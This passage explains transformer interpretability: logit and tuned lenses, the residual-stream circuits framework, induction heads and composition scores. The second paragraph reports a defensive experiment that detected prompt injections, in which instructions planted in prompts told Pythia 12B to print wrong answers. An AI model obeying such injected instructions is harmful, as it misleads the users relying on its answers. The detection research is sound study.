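A trained lens could still rely on patterns that the model does not use. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M that most affected the lens's output. They replaced the stream's value along each direction with its average and measured how much the output changed, then made the same replacements inside the running model. Directions with larger effects on the lens tended to have larger effects on the model (rank correlation 0.89), and none had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions at each layer with values from another text.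 The resulting change in the model's prediction was somewhat closer to the change in the tuned lens's prediction than to the change in the logit lens's.

They also tried to use predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that hijack a model. On nine multiple-choice tasks, they gave Pythia 12B normal prompts and prompts with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. A standard outlier detector using tuned-lens predictions was perfect or nearly perfect on five of the tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most. But a simpler detector using one middle layer's raw activations matched the tuned lens on those five tasks and clearly beat it on two others, so the result doesn't show that reading out predictions helps with detection.

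The training objective also has a drawback, which is that it rewards a translator equally for undoing a rotation and for doing some of the later layers' work, provided an affine map can do it. In the toy model, training would push the middle reading from 88% toward the final 95%, even though the feed-forward layer hasn't run yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a newer lens, reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output when a model works through unstated intermediate steps, and that the plain logit lens is more useful in those cases.

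### How researchers use the lenses now

Many recent papers use the logit lens to find the layer at which an answer appears. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement*, gave GPT-2 several documents and a question that only one of them answered. The right token usually became the top prediction in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, the prediction took more layers to settle after the right token first ranked highest.

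Sometimes the right answer appears in an intermediate layer's prediction but is gone by the last layer. Belrose and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding of this by Halawi and colleagues, using prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. In BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at about 40 to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for the same pattern when models count the letters in a word. It applies the lens before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer to locate where the model suppresses the right count.

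The choice of lens can change which predictions we read from a network's middle layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) decodes what single components write, and reports a middle-layer accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 with the raw unembedding and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens (the tuned lens). With the tuned lens, the circuit behind one completion became visible about six layers earlier than with the raw unembedding. One feed-forward unit in layer 3 already promoted "worst" after a passage about "the best of times", and one in layer 5 decoded to "opposite".

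Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found something close to the rotating model in Huginn-3.5B, which runs the same four blocks repeatedly before two closing blocks produce the output. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens often produced digits after the first three blocks of each pass. After the fourth, it produced words like "unity" and "friendships". When they passed the fourth block's output through the closing blocks before applying the lens, it produced digits. The closing blocks may have computed some of this rather than just translated it, but the fourth block's output clearly held numerical information that the unembedding alone couldn't decode. Lu and colleagues conclude that anyone using a lens has to check it layer by layer.

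They wanted to see whether Huginn works in steps, in which case a 6 would show up before the 7 when it computes 2 × 3 + 1. They found little evidence that it does, but acknowledge that their tools could have missed it. Researchers more often make the opposite inference, treating a readable intermediate result as evidence of actual reasoning. According to *MicroLens* (2026), they have used lens readings to argue that multilingual models pass through English and that models work out the intermediate steps of multi-step questions internally. But as Barez and colleagues point out, a decoded token shows at most what someone could recover from an activation, and the model may not use that information. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, while information the model does rely on may never reach the top of the list.

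Researchers who want to make a causal claim therefore combine the lens with interventions. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer model to do arithmetic in six extra positions that hold vectors instead of written text. Given 2, 5 and 7, for example, it had to compute 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 and then 11 × 7 + 1 = 78, which is 28 modulo 50. With the logit lens, they could decode the intermediate result (11 in this example) at all six positions, with an average probability between 0.359 and 0.709. They then ran the model with a wrong second number and replaced the vector at one position with its value from the correct run. This restored the right answer about 80% of the time at the first position and about 70% at the second. Replacing the vector at a later position never restored it, even though the intermediate result could still be decoded there.

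## The 2021 framework: layers that read and write, and heads split into QK and OV circuits

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped early, but it doesn't show which parts of the model are responsible. In a December 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked on that problem by trying to reverse-engineer transformers, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The Distill Circuits thread had attempted this for the image network InceptionV1, but nobody had a comparable project for language models. The group started with very small transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts.

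### A channel that does no processing

In this framework, the layers do all the processing, and the stream only carries the running sum from one layer to the next. Earlier researchers often called this vector the "embedding". Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" partly because attention heads often add information about other tokens to the vector at a given position.

If reading and writing are both linear, then one can work out how any layer affects any later one. Suppose an early component computes activations a and writes W_O a to the stream. A later component reads with the matrix W_I, so it receives

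W_I (… + W_O a + …) = … + (W_I W_O) a + …

where the dots stand for everything other components wrote. The early component affects the later one as if the matrix W_I W_O connected them directly, however many layers lie between them. The entries of this product are called virtual weights, because the model behaves as if it had them but never computes them.

In the toy model from the first section, the attention head writes along (0, 1) and the feed-forward neuron reads with (0, ½), so the virtual weight between them is ½. The head writes 2 units, so the neuron receives 1. The embedding lies along (1, 0), so its virtual weight with the neuron is zero and it adds nothing to the neuron's input. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, so the virtual weights between two layers form a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Each entry is the dot product of an earlier neuron's write vector and a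 later neuron's read vector.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses virtual weights to explain why researchers can draw a transformer as a graph with connections between distant components. It also points out that virtual weights cover only the path from one component's write to another's read. The nonlinear steps happen inside the components, and the method would fail if anything nonlinear acted on the stream between them. A large virtual weight shows only that one component could affect another. The earlier component may be inactive on the inputs that matter, or something in between may cancel what it wrote.

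### More neurons than dimensions

A stream with hundreds or thousands of dimensions can carry several signals at once if layers store them in different subspaces. Elhage and colleagues checked how much of this space the input and output vocabularies take up. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the embeddings and unembeddings. In models with large streams, both were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for communication between layers.

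Many components may need to share the residual stream. In a 50-layer model with four neurons per stream dimension in each feed-forward layer, layer 25 has about 25 × 4 = 100 neurons per dimension before it and about 100 after it that might read what the earlier ones wrote. The neurons can't each have their own dimension, so Elhage and colleagues infer that they communicate in superposition, packing more signals into the stream than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. Elhage and colleagues expect this to make the stream's vector unusually hard to interpret, which is a major reason they study virtual weights instead.

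The ratio of 100 overstates the demand for dimensions, because many neurons are inactive at any given position and several can write along similar directions. But even if only 10% were active, the low end of the range Geva and colleagues found, there would be ten active earlier neurons per dimension.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calculates how small changes to the stream's starting vector affect the final one. It summarizes the result as an effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that have a substantial effect. The effective rank was 6.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, and about 326 in an OLMo model before training, so the architecture alone doesn't cause the low rank. The paper treats the trained value as an upper limit on how many independent features can pass from the embedding to the output. This claim is too strong, because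 effective rank gives little weight to faint effects, which can still decide between two close candidates for the next word. The measurement also doesn't count what the layers in between write for one another.

### Deleting by adding the opposite

If space in the stream is scarce, a model would benefit from deleting information it no longer uses. The toy model's feed-forward layer erased a coordinate by adding its negative. A component has to read a varying value before it can erase it this way. For example, a neuron that reads along (0, 1) and writes along (0, −1) would turn (1, 2) into (1, 0). *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a feed-forward layer can erase a stored vector of length one in this way. If a parallel layer writes something new in the same place, the two layers together overwrite the old value.

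Elhage and colleagues saw hints that trained models delete information from the residual stream. Some neurons had input and output weights with a very negative cosine similarity, so the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Some heads attended mainly to the current token and multiplied what they read by a matrix with large negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line, so a negative eigenvalue reverses the vector. The researchers called this "memory management", but cautioned that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

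These observations came before the paper's description of the residual stream as a communication channel. The contributions statement credits Nelson Elhage with discovering the evidence of memory management by neurons, and says that this discovery informed the description. The description is therefore partly a response to what the group saw in trained models, as well as a way of rewriting equations.

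Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, followed up on the point about opposite input and output weights in 12 newer models. These models have gated neurons, which take two readings of the stream and multiply one by a nonlinear function of the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons wrote roughly along a direction they also read, and over 80% of those strengthened the direction when a separate condition held. Strengthening dominated the early-middle layers of all 12 models. The typical cosine between the linear input and output weights turned negative only in later layers, whereas researchers had found neurons with opposite weights mostly in GPT-2's earlier layers.

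Deleting information near the end of a model does little to free space for later layers, because few remain. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that late neurons instead remove information the model doesn't need for predicting the next token. Their analysis relied mainly on weights, which can mislead. In one of their case studies, the weights of an OLMo-7B neuron suggest that it removes the direction for "again", but the neuron sometimes strengthened that direction when "again" was a plausible next word.

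There is stronger evidence from a small model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream, which Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They followed the output of one first-layer head through the rest of the model. If b is that output and x is the stream at a later point, then

(x · b) / (b · b)

measures how much of b is present in x. The median stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to b, and together they removed about 91% of it. To check that these heads were responding to b, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the input to their value matrices and left the rest of the stream alone. The median then stayed at 0.91. This establishes that real deletion occurs, although one head in a small model can't tell us how common it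 is.

Old information in the stream can also fade without being deleted. Ferrando and colleagues report that in several language models, the norms of the stream vector and of the matrices that write to it grow exponentially from layer to layer. Each component normalizes the copy it reads, so a contribution of fixed size becomes a smaller share of what later components receive.

### From one large matrix to twelve heads

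The rule that a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs follows from how matrix multiplication works. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a result vector r with 64 entries at every position. The usual formula stacks the 12 results into a vector of 768 entries and multiplies it by a 768 × 768 output matrix. Now cut that matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns each, called W_O^1 to W_O^12. In a matrix multiplication, each column multiplies exactly one entry of the vector, so the first block multiplies only r_1, the second only r_2, and so on:

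[W_O^1 … W_O^12] · [r_1; …; r_12] = W_O^1 r_1 + … + W_O^12 r_12

Hardware handles one large multiplication faster than 12 small ones, which explains why programmers use the stacked version.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Each head has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn a stream vector of 768 numbers into one of 64, so they have 64 rows and 768 columns. W_O turns a vector of 64 numbers back into one of 768.

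The score that a head at position i gives to position j, leaving out the constant divisor, is the dot product of a query and a key:

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The two matrices appear only as a product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. If A_ij are the attention weights that softmax produces from these scores, the head's output is W_O times the weighted average of the values W_V x_j. W_O can move inside the sum, just as W_U does in direct logit attribution:

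W_O (Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The output and value matrices likewise matter only through their product, W_OV = W_O W_V. The QK circuit, built on W_QK, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, built on W_OV, determines what the head copies from those positions and how it writes the result.

Both products are 768 × 768 matrices with 589,824 entries, but their rank is at most 64. The pair of smaller matrices behind each product has only 98,304 entries, and Elhage and colleagues say that running a model with the products would be horribly inefficient. But the products are better for analysis because individual queries and keys are partly arbitrary. If we doubled every query and halved every key, the scores and W_QK would stay the same.

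Suppose W_OV in the toy model's head copies a vector's first coordinate into the second and discards the rest, and the earlier token's vector is (2, 0). If the head gives that token all its attention, it writes (0, 2). If it splits its attention equally between that token and the current one, whose vector is (1, 0), it writes half of (0, 2) plus half of (0, 1), which is (0, 1.5). Only the attention weights differ between the two cases, since W_OV transforms each source vector in the same way.

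*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* warns that these circuits are easy to confuse with virtual weights. W_QK and W_OV each combine matrices from the same head, while virtual weights combine one component's write matrix with a later component's read matrix. An attention head has three read matrices, so an earlier component can influence it through its queries, keys or values. Two-layer models use such connections to form induction heads, Elhage and colleagues' term for heads that continue repeated sequences.

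### Thirteen paths through one layer

A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Its logits are W_U W_E t, where W_E is the embedding matrix and t is a vector with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token. With no information about earlier tokens, it can learn only how often each token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

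Adding a layer with 12 heads gives the following stream vector at position i, ignoring normalization:

x_i = W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h W_E t_j

Multiplying every term by the unembedding gives the logits:

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

There are 13 paths, the direct path from the zero-layer model and one for each head. In a one-layer model, every path starts and ends at the vocabulary, so its weights describe relations between tokens. An entry in a head's matrix W_U W_OV W_E shows how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. Similarly, an entry in W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E shows how strongly one token, as the current token, attends to another. (The models in the paper add position information just before W_Q and W_K, so it affects attention without entering the stream.)

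The formula is not linear in the tokens, because the attention weights also depend on them. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining that they run the model twice, recording every attention weight in the first run and forcing the model to use those weights in the second, whatever its queries and keys would give. With attention frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so each path's contribution can be studied by itself. Why the heads attended where they did is a separate question, which one answers with the QK circuit.

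### Skip-trigrams

In a one-layer model, each head's QK circuit connects the current token to an earlier one, and its OV circuit connects that earlier token to a possible next one. The three tokens form a skip-trigram, such as "keep … in mind", where any amount of text may come between "keep" and "in".

Elhage and colleagues searched the matrices for large entries and found many skip-trigrams. When "Israel" appeared earlier in the text, the token "K" raised the probability of "nes", the next part of "Knesset". Other skip-trigrams reflected how the vocabulary splits words. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but "Ralph" without one is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads at "R" attended back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

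"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also reports systematic errors. A head's effect is roughly a product of two functions, one of the earlier and current tokens and the other of the earlier and next tokens, so the head can't set its effect separately for each combination of the three. Suppose a head gives half its attention to "keep" when the current token is either "in" or "at", and that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 to each logit in both cases. It promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

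The direct path could lower the logit of "bay" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" had appeared. Elhage and colleagues often saw this kind of error in the weights, and they present the finding as an early example of using interpretability to understand a model's failures. They did not measure how much these errors worsen the model's predictions, and they leave open whether larger models make the same errors.

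A table of skip-trigrams also leaves out competition for attention. A head's attention weights add up to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. Suppose "keep" has a score of 2 and every other token scores far lower, so "keep" gets nearly all the attention. Adding a token with a score of 6 cuts attention to "keep" to about 2%, and the push toward "mind" almost disappears. Independent skip-trigrams can't reproduce this. They could make the added token lower the logit of "mind", but it would also do so in texts without "keep". Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attention to one token depends on all the others. Reading entries one at a time can therefore misdescribe what a head does on real text.

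### Ten heads that copy

Most of the skip-trigrams shown in the 2021 paper are cases of copying, where attending to a token raises that token's own logit. The QK circuit limits this to places where the token could plausibly come next. Copying is a crude way of learning from context, since it makes a token that has already appeared more likely to appear again.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head's OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to summarize in a single number whether the head copies. An eigenvector of the OV circuit is a weighted mixture of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to this mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. The mixture might be plural words or different capitalizations of one word. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model they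 examined, 10 out of 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to count as significant copying.

The low rank makes the calculation practical. The nonzero eigenvalues of a product AB equal those of BA, so one can compute them from a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. For example, in a two-token vocabulary, the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Positive eigenvalues do imply that tokens raise their own logits on average, because the eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum, here −1 + 4 = 3. Elhage and colleagues also examined the diagonals and inspected many of the largest entries by hand, and both checks were consistent with the eigenvalues. The result for this model therefore seems solid, though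 the exact count depends on the chosen threshold.

### What the framework sets aside

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a huge linear regression or a large database. They know how the model produces an answer, but it has far too many entries for anyone to keep in mind.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls its lack of feed-forward layers a major weakness. A third of a model's parameters lie outside these layers, but attention alone can explain even fewer, because many attention heads interact with feed-forward layers. The residual stream's linearity still helps in analyzing a feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs. One can calculate how strongly each token excites a neuron in the first layer, or how a neuron in the last layer changes each logit. But the nonlinear function between input and output prevents the full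 expansion into paths, so one also has to know what the neurons represent. The researchers had little success in working this out, except for some neurons near the start of models that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

The 2021 framework also mostly leaves normalization out of its equations. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's average, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies learned weights and constants. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which can be merged into the matrix that reads the result. The division multiplies all the terms entering a component by the same factor, which preserves their relative sizes, but paths through different layers are harder to compare because each layer has its own factor. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of November 2026, still use this simplification and introduce the stream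 as the channel through which components exchange information.

The framework's algebra relies on layers adding their outputs to the residual stream and reading from it linearly. Layers don't have to represent a concept along the same direction, because virtual weights are computed from the layers' actual write and read matrices, which reflect any change in direction. Narrow subspaces matter for the claim that layers can keep their signals separate, but the path expansion works without them.

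Most of the mathematics is not new, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't require the idea of a channel. The idea is more useful as a guide to what to look for, such as whether a later component reads what an earlier one wrote, or whether something deletes it first.

### Studying what goes into the sum

Elhage and colleagues say their work starts from much the same observation as nostalgebraist's logit lens, which also exploits the linear structure of the residual stream. But they conclude that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". It is a sum of what many heads and neurons have written, so they prefer to multiply out the weights and see how each part connects to the logits. They then try to carry this linear analysis as far back into the model as possible.

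The toy model's table of logit shares is a small example of this accounting, which is exact apart from normalization and doesn't depend on whether the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output. In the hypothetical model whose layers rotate the stream, the terms still add up to the correct logits, even though the lens is misleading. But the terms would be hard to interpret, because some layers would write large vectors that others cancel.

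Cancellation causes problems in trained models too. The early head that Janiak and colleagues studied writes a vector that happens to align with the unembeddings of a few tokens, including "bottom". Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicted "bottom". Direct logit attribution indicated that the early head raised the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution barely changed, so the head couldn't have been using the prompt to distinguish between the words.

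Across 30 text samples, the later heads that erase this head's output removed about 61% of its apparent effect on the difference between the top two logits. The logit lens avoids this error when applied after the erasure, because it decodes the whole residual stream. To avoid the error while studying components separately, Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with activation patching, which also measures a component's indirect effects through later layers.

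## Induction heads and the mapping of connections between components

Direct logit attribution can miss components whose output is mainly read by later components. The best-known example is the earlier head whose output an induction head uses to continue a repeated sequence. Elhage and colleagues found such pairs of heads in two-layer models without feed-forward layers.

### Three kinds of composition

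Elhage and colleagues use the term "composition" for a later head reading what an earlier one wrote. In Q-composition the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, in K-composition it affects the keys, and in V-composition it affects the values.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. To see how, split the stream at each position into w, the part that the earlier head wrote, and u, everything else. The score that the later head at position i gives to position j is then

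(u_i + w_i)ᵀ W_QK (u_j + w_j) = u_iᵀ W_QK u_j + w_iᵀ W_QK u_j + u_iᵀ W_QK w_j + w_iᵀ W_QK w_j

The term w_iᵀ W_QK u_j is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters on the query side. The term u_iᵀ W_QK w_j is K-composition, because the output enters on the key side. In w_iᵀ W_QK w_j, it enters on both sides. The remaining term, u_iᵀ W_QK u_j, is the score the later head would give if the earlier head had written nothing.

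V-composition changes what the later head moves. If one head moves information from position k to position j, and a later head moves it from j to i, the pair moves it from k to i. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the two behave like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention weights are the product of the two heads' attention matrices, and its OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits. Two heads that each attend to the previous token would form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

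### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again. An induction head raises the logit of B.

A first-layer head at B's position attends to the previous token and writes A's identity into the stream there, in a different subspace from B's own embedding. When A appears again, a second-layer head computes its query from A's embedding and its keys from the subspace the first head wrote to. B's key matches the query because it encodes A, the token before B. The second-layer head therefore attends to B, and its OV circuit copies B's own embedding to the current position in a form that raises B's logit.

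A stream of four numbers is enough to show this. The first two encode the token at a position, with (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The other two start at zero, and the previous-token head fills them in. For the text A B A, the stream then looks like this:

| Position | Token | Own token | Previous token | Match with the query (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
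| 3 | A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

At position 3, the induction head uses the current token, (1, 0), as its query and the previous-token entries as its keys. If the head multiplies each match by 5, softmax gives position 2 about 98.7% of the attention. The head then copies position 2's own token, (0, 1), which is B.

Without the previous-token head, every key would be (0, 0) and the induction head would spread its attention evenly. A one-layer model can't solve this problem, because a head's score depends only on the tokens at the two positions, not on the tokens before them. Copying heads in one-layer models repeat a token wherever it could plausibly come next. An induction head instead uses what followed the current token earlier in the text, so it can repeat a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training.

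Attention patterns alone show that the second head attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, but they don't show how the first head contributes, because it just seems to attend one step back. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone who ignored K-composition would completely misunderstand the first head's role. The explanation needs additivity, to separate w from u, and linear access, to multiply one head's matrices by another's. It doesn't need shared coordinates throughout the model, because only the two heads have to use the same subspace. Dong and colleagues had already multiplied out paths through several heads, so the mathematics predated the framework. The framework added the question of which head reads what another has written, and it seems unlikely that anyone would have explained these heads without asking it.

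### Tests in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues first tested their induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Such text is nothing like the training data, and knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict it. The heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

The explanation also makes two predictions about the weights. The head's OV circuit should copy tokens, and the K-composition term should match a token with itself. Written in terms of tokens, that term is

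W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E

where W_OV^prev belongs to the previous-token head. Both this matrix and the head's full OV matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in all the induction heads they did. The researchers had picked out these heads because of their large K-composition, so they considered whether the test was circular. They argue that it isn't, since a large matrix product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. That seems right, although positive eigenvalues show only that tokens match or copy themselves on average.

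Another test measured the combined effect of V-composition, since many small effects could add up even though no single virtual head had seemed important. A virtual head has no output of its own to delete, so the researchers ran the model several times with its attention frozen to the normal pattern. In one run, they saved every head's output without adding it to the stream, which left only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. In the next, they added the saved outputs to include paths through one head, and saved the new outputs that resulted. They added those new outputs in the following run to include paths through two heads. The drop in loss from each run to the next measures what the longer paths contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little, and the second-layer heads mattered most. Because attention was frozen, the test can't measure the importance of Q- or K-composition.

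Elhage and colleagues later corrected their diagram of which heads compose with which. The original showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. The error arose because their software, to save time, reordered a product of matrices before measuring its size. Reordering preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the product's size, even to zero. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism still holds, though the model's circuit is more complicated than a single pair of heads.

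### Induction heads in larger models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines whether induction heads account for in-context learning, defined as a model's improvement in prediction as it sees more of a text. They measured this improvement in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Because tracing weights is hard in large models, they defined induction heads by behavior. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's logit.

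In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The 500th token's advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One model's predictions on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book changed in the way induction heads would produce. It got much better at the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

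Induction heads and in-context learning could still appear together by coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each key mix in the key of the token before it. This makes induction possible in a single layer. With the change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they normally fail to do, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The researchers also ablated heads in small models, and in those without feed-forward layers, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

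Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their large models, and they describe the evidence from those models as mainly correlational. Other kinds of composition might form in the same period and matter more in a model with many heads. But some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. When a text repeated a sentence in another language, one head attended to the corresponding words. In a test with made-up sentence patterns, another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the same pattern. Such heads may match abstract features the way simpler ones match tokens, though the researchers could not trace the mechanism.

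Induction heads can also work through Q-composition, in which a head's queries depend on an earlier head's output. There is evidence that in GPT-2, an earlier head attends to previous occurrences of the current token and copies their positions. A later head then uses this information in its query, shifting the positions forward by one and attending there. This works because GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream.

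Later work extended the ablations to larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing all induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On synthetic token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. These ablations are good causal evidence for that task, but they don't measure how much of the improvement on ordinary text comes from induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads form later when training contexts are longer.

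### Scoring a connection

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a way to find composing heads from their weights alone. If one component writes with matrix W and a later one reads with matrix R, the composition score is

C = ||RW|| / (||R|| ||W||)

Here ||·|| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two heads, W is the earlier head's OV circuit. R is the later head's W_QK for K-composition, the transpose of that W_QK for Q-composition, and the later head's OV circuit for V-composition. The score ranges from 0 to 1. In the toy model from the first section, the attention head writes along (0, 1) and the neuron reads with (0, ½), so their score is ½ / (½ × 1) = 1. The current token's embedding lies along (1, 0), so its score with the neuron is 0.

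Wang shows that rotating either component's directions at random gives C² an expected value of exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so a chance score is about √(1/768) ≈ 0.036. The same baseline applies to neurons and heads.

Wang also shows that C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between every direction the writer uses and every direction the reader uses, with more weight on the directions they use more strongly. Averaging can hide a narrow channel. If two heads in GPT-2 small each used 64 directions equally, shared exactly one, and were otherwise aligned at random, their score would be about 0.039, barely above chance.

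Merullo and colleagues found this problem in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In the example above, the part that writes the shared direction would score 0.125 on its own. In GPT-2 small, one part of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a connection score with head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's parts.

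Head 9.9 copies names from earlier in a text, and 8.6 is one of four known heads that steer it away from a repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring part of the head noticeably weakened this effect in three of the four, typically by 7 to 14%. Merullo and colleagues also replaced a head's output with chosen multiples of the direction that one part writes. This switched head 9.9's attention between the first and second name, regardless of which was correct, so the direction seems to encode a position in the text rather than a particular name.

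The researchers then tested longer lists. They gave GPT-2 a shopping list, followed by the same list in a different order with one item missing, and the model had to name the missing item. Three of these directions form a three-dimensional space, and different regions of it made head 9.9 attend to different items. When the researchers set the heads' output to the region for the right item, accuracy on three-item lists rose from 64% to 86%. This shows that the space controls which item the model picks, though it isn't a practical fix because one has to know where the answer is. With nine or ten items, the regions became small and fragmented, which may be one reason GPT-2 does poorly on longer lists.

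These results are good evidence for narrow subspaces. The exception mentioned earlier was K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. This is the best-known case of two heads communicating through the stream, and it is not known to use a narrow channel. One possible reason for the exception is that the previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, while steering attention away from a name requires only a signal for its position.

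### A map of every connection

Merullo and colleagues began with heads whose roles they knew. Wang instead scored every possible connection in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The connections fall into 18 classes, including head to head through the keys, neuron to neuron, and embedding to neuron. GPT-2 small has about 630 million possible connections, which Wang mapped in 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

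Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70 to 89% of each model's head pairs scored more than two standard deviations from chance. In randomly initialized models, only about 5% did. Some trained pairs scored well above chance. Others scored below it, which means the later head reads mostly from parts of the residual stream that the earlier head doesn't write to. Low scores were especially common for V-composition, which fits its small role in the two-layer model. In two Pythia models, high scores appeared within the first thousand training steps, and most of the low ones developed later.

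Nearly half of GPT-2 small's component pairs score significantly above chance, so beating chance isn't enough to identify a circuit. Wang compared each pair with others of the same kind and the same number of layers apart, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 connections between heads. A clustering algorithm sorted the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, and a known previous-token head, 4.11, had the highest K-composition score with each of them. Wang built the map without choosing any behavior in advance, but identifying the community involved in induction required a behavioral test.

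To check that community's role, Wang gave the model a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy. The drop in loss from the first block to the second measures copying. Replacing the outputs of all 30 of its heads with their averages removed 94.7% of that drop, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. Ablating head 4.11 alone removed only 1.9%, although it ranks first in the map among the heads that write to the induction heads' keys. Other heads can presumably do the same job, and composition scores don't show whether a connection has a substitute.

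The results for other models were mixed. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and ablating it removed 97.1% of copying, while ablating the same number of other heads removed 2.9%. But in GPT-Neo-125M, ablating random sets of the same size removed 63.5%, so Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

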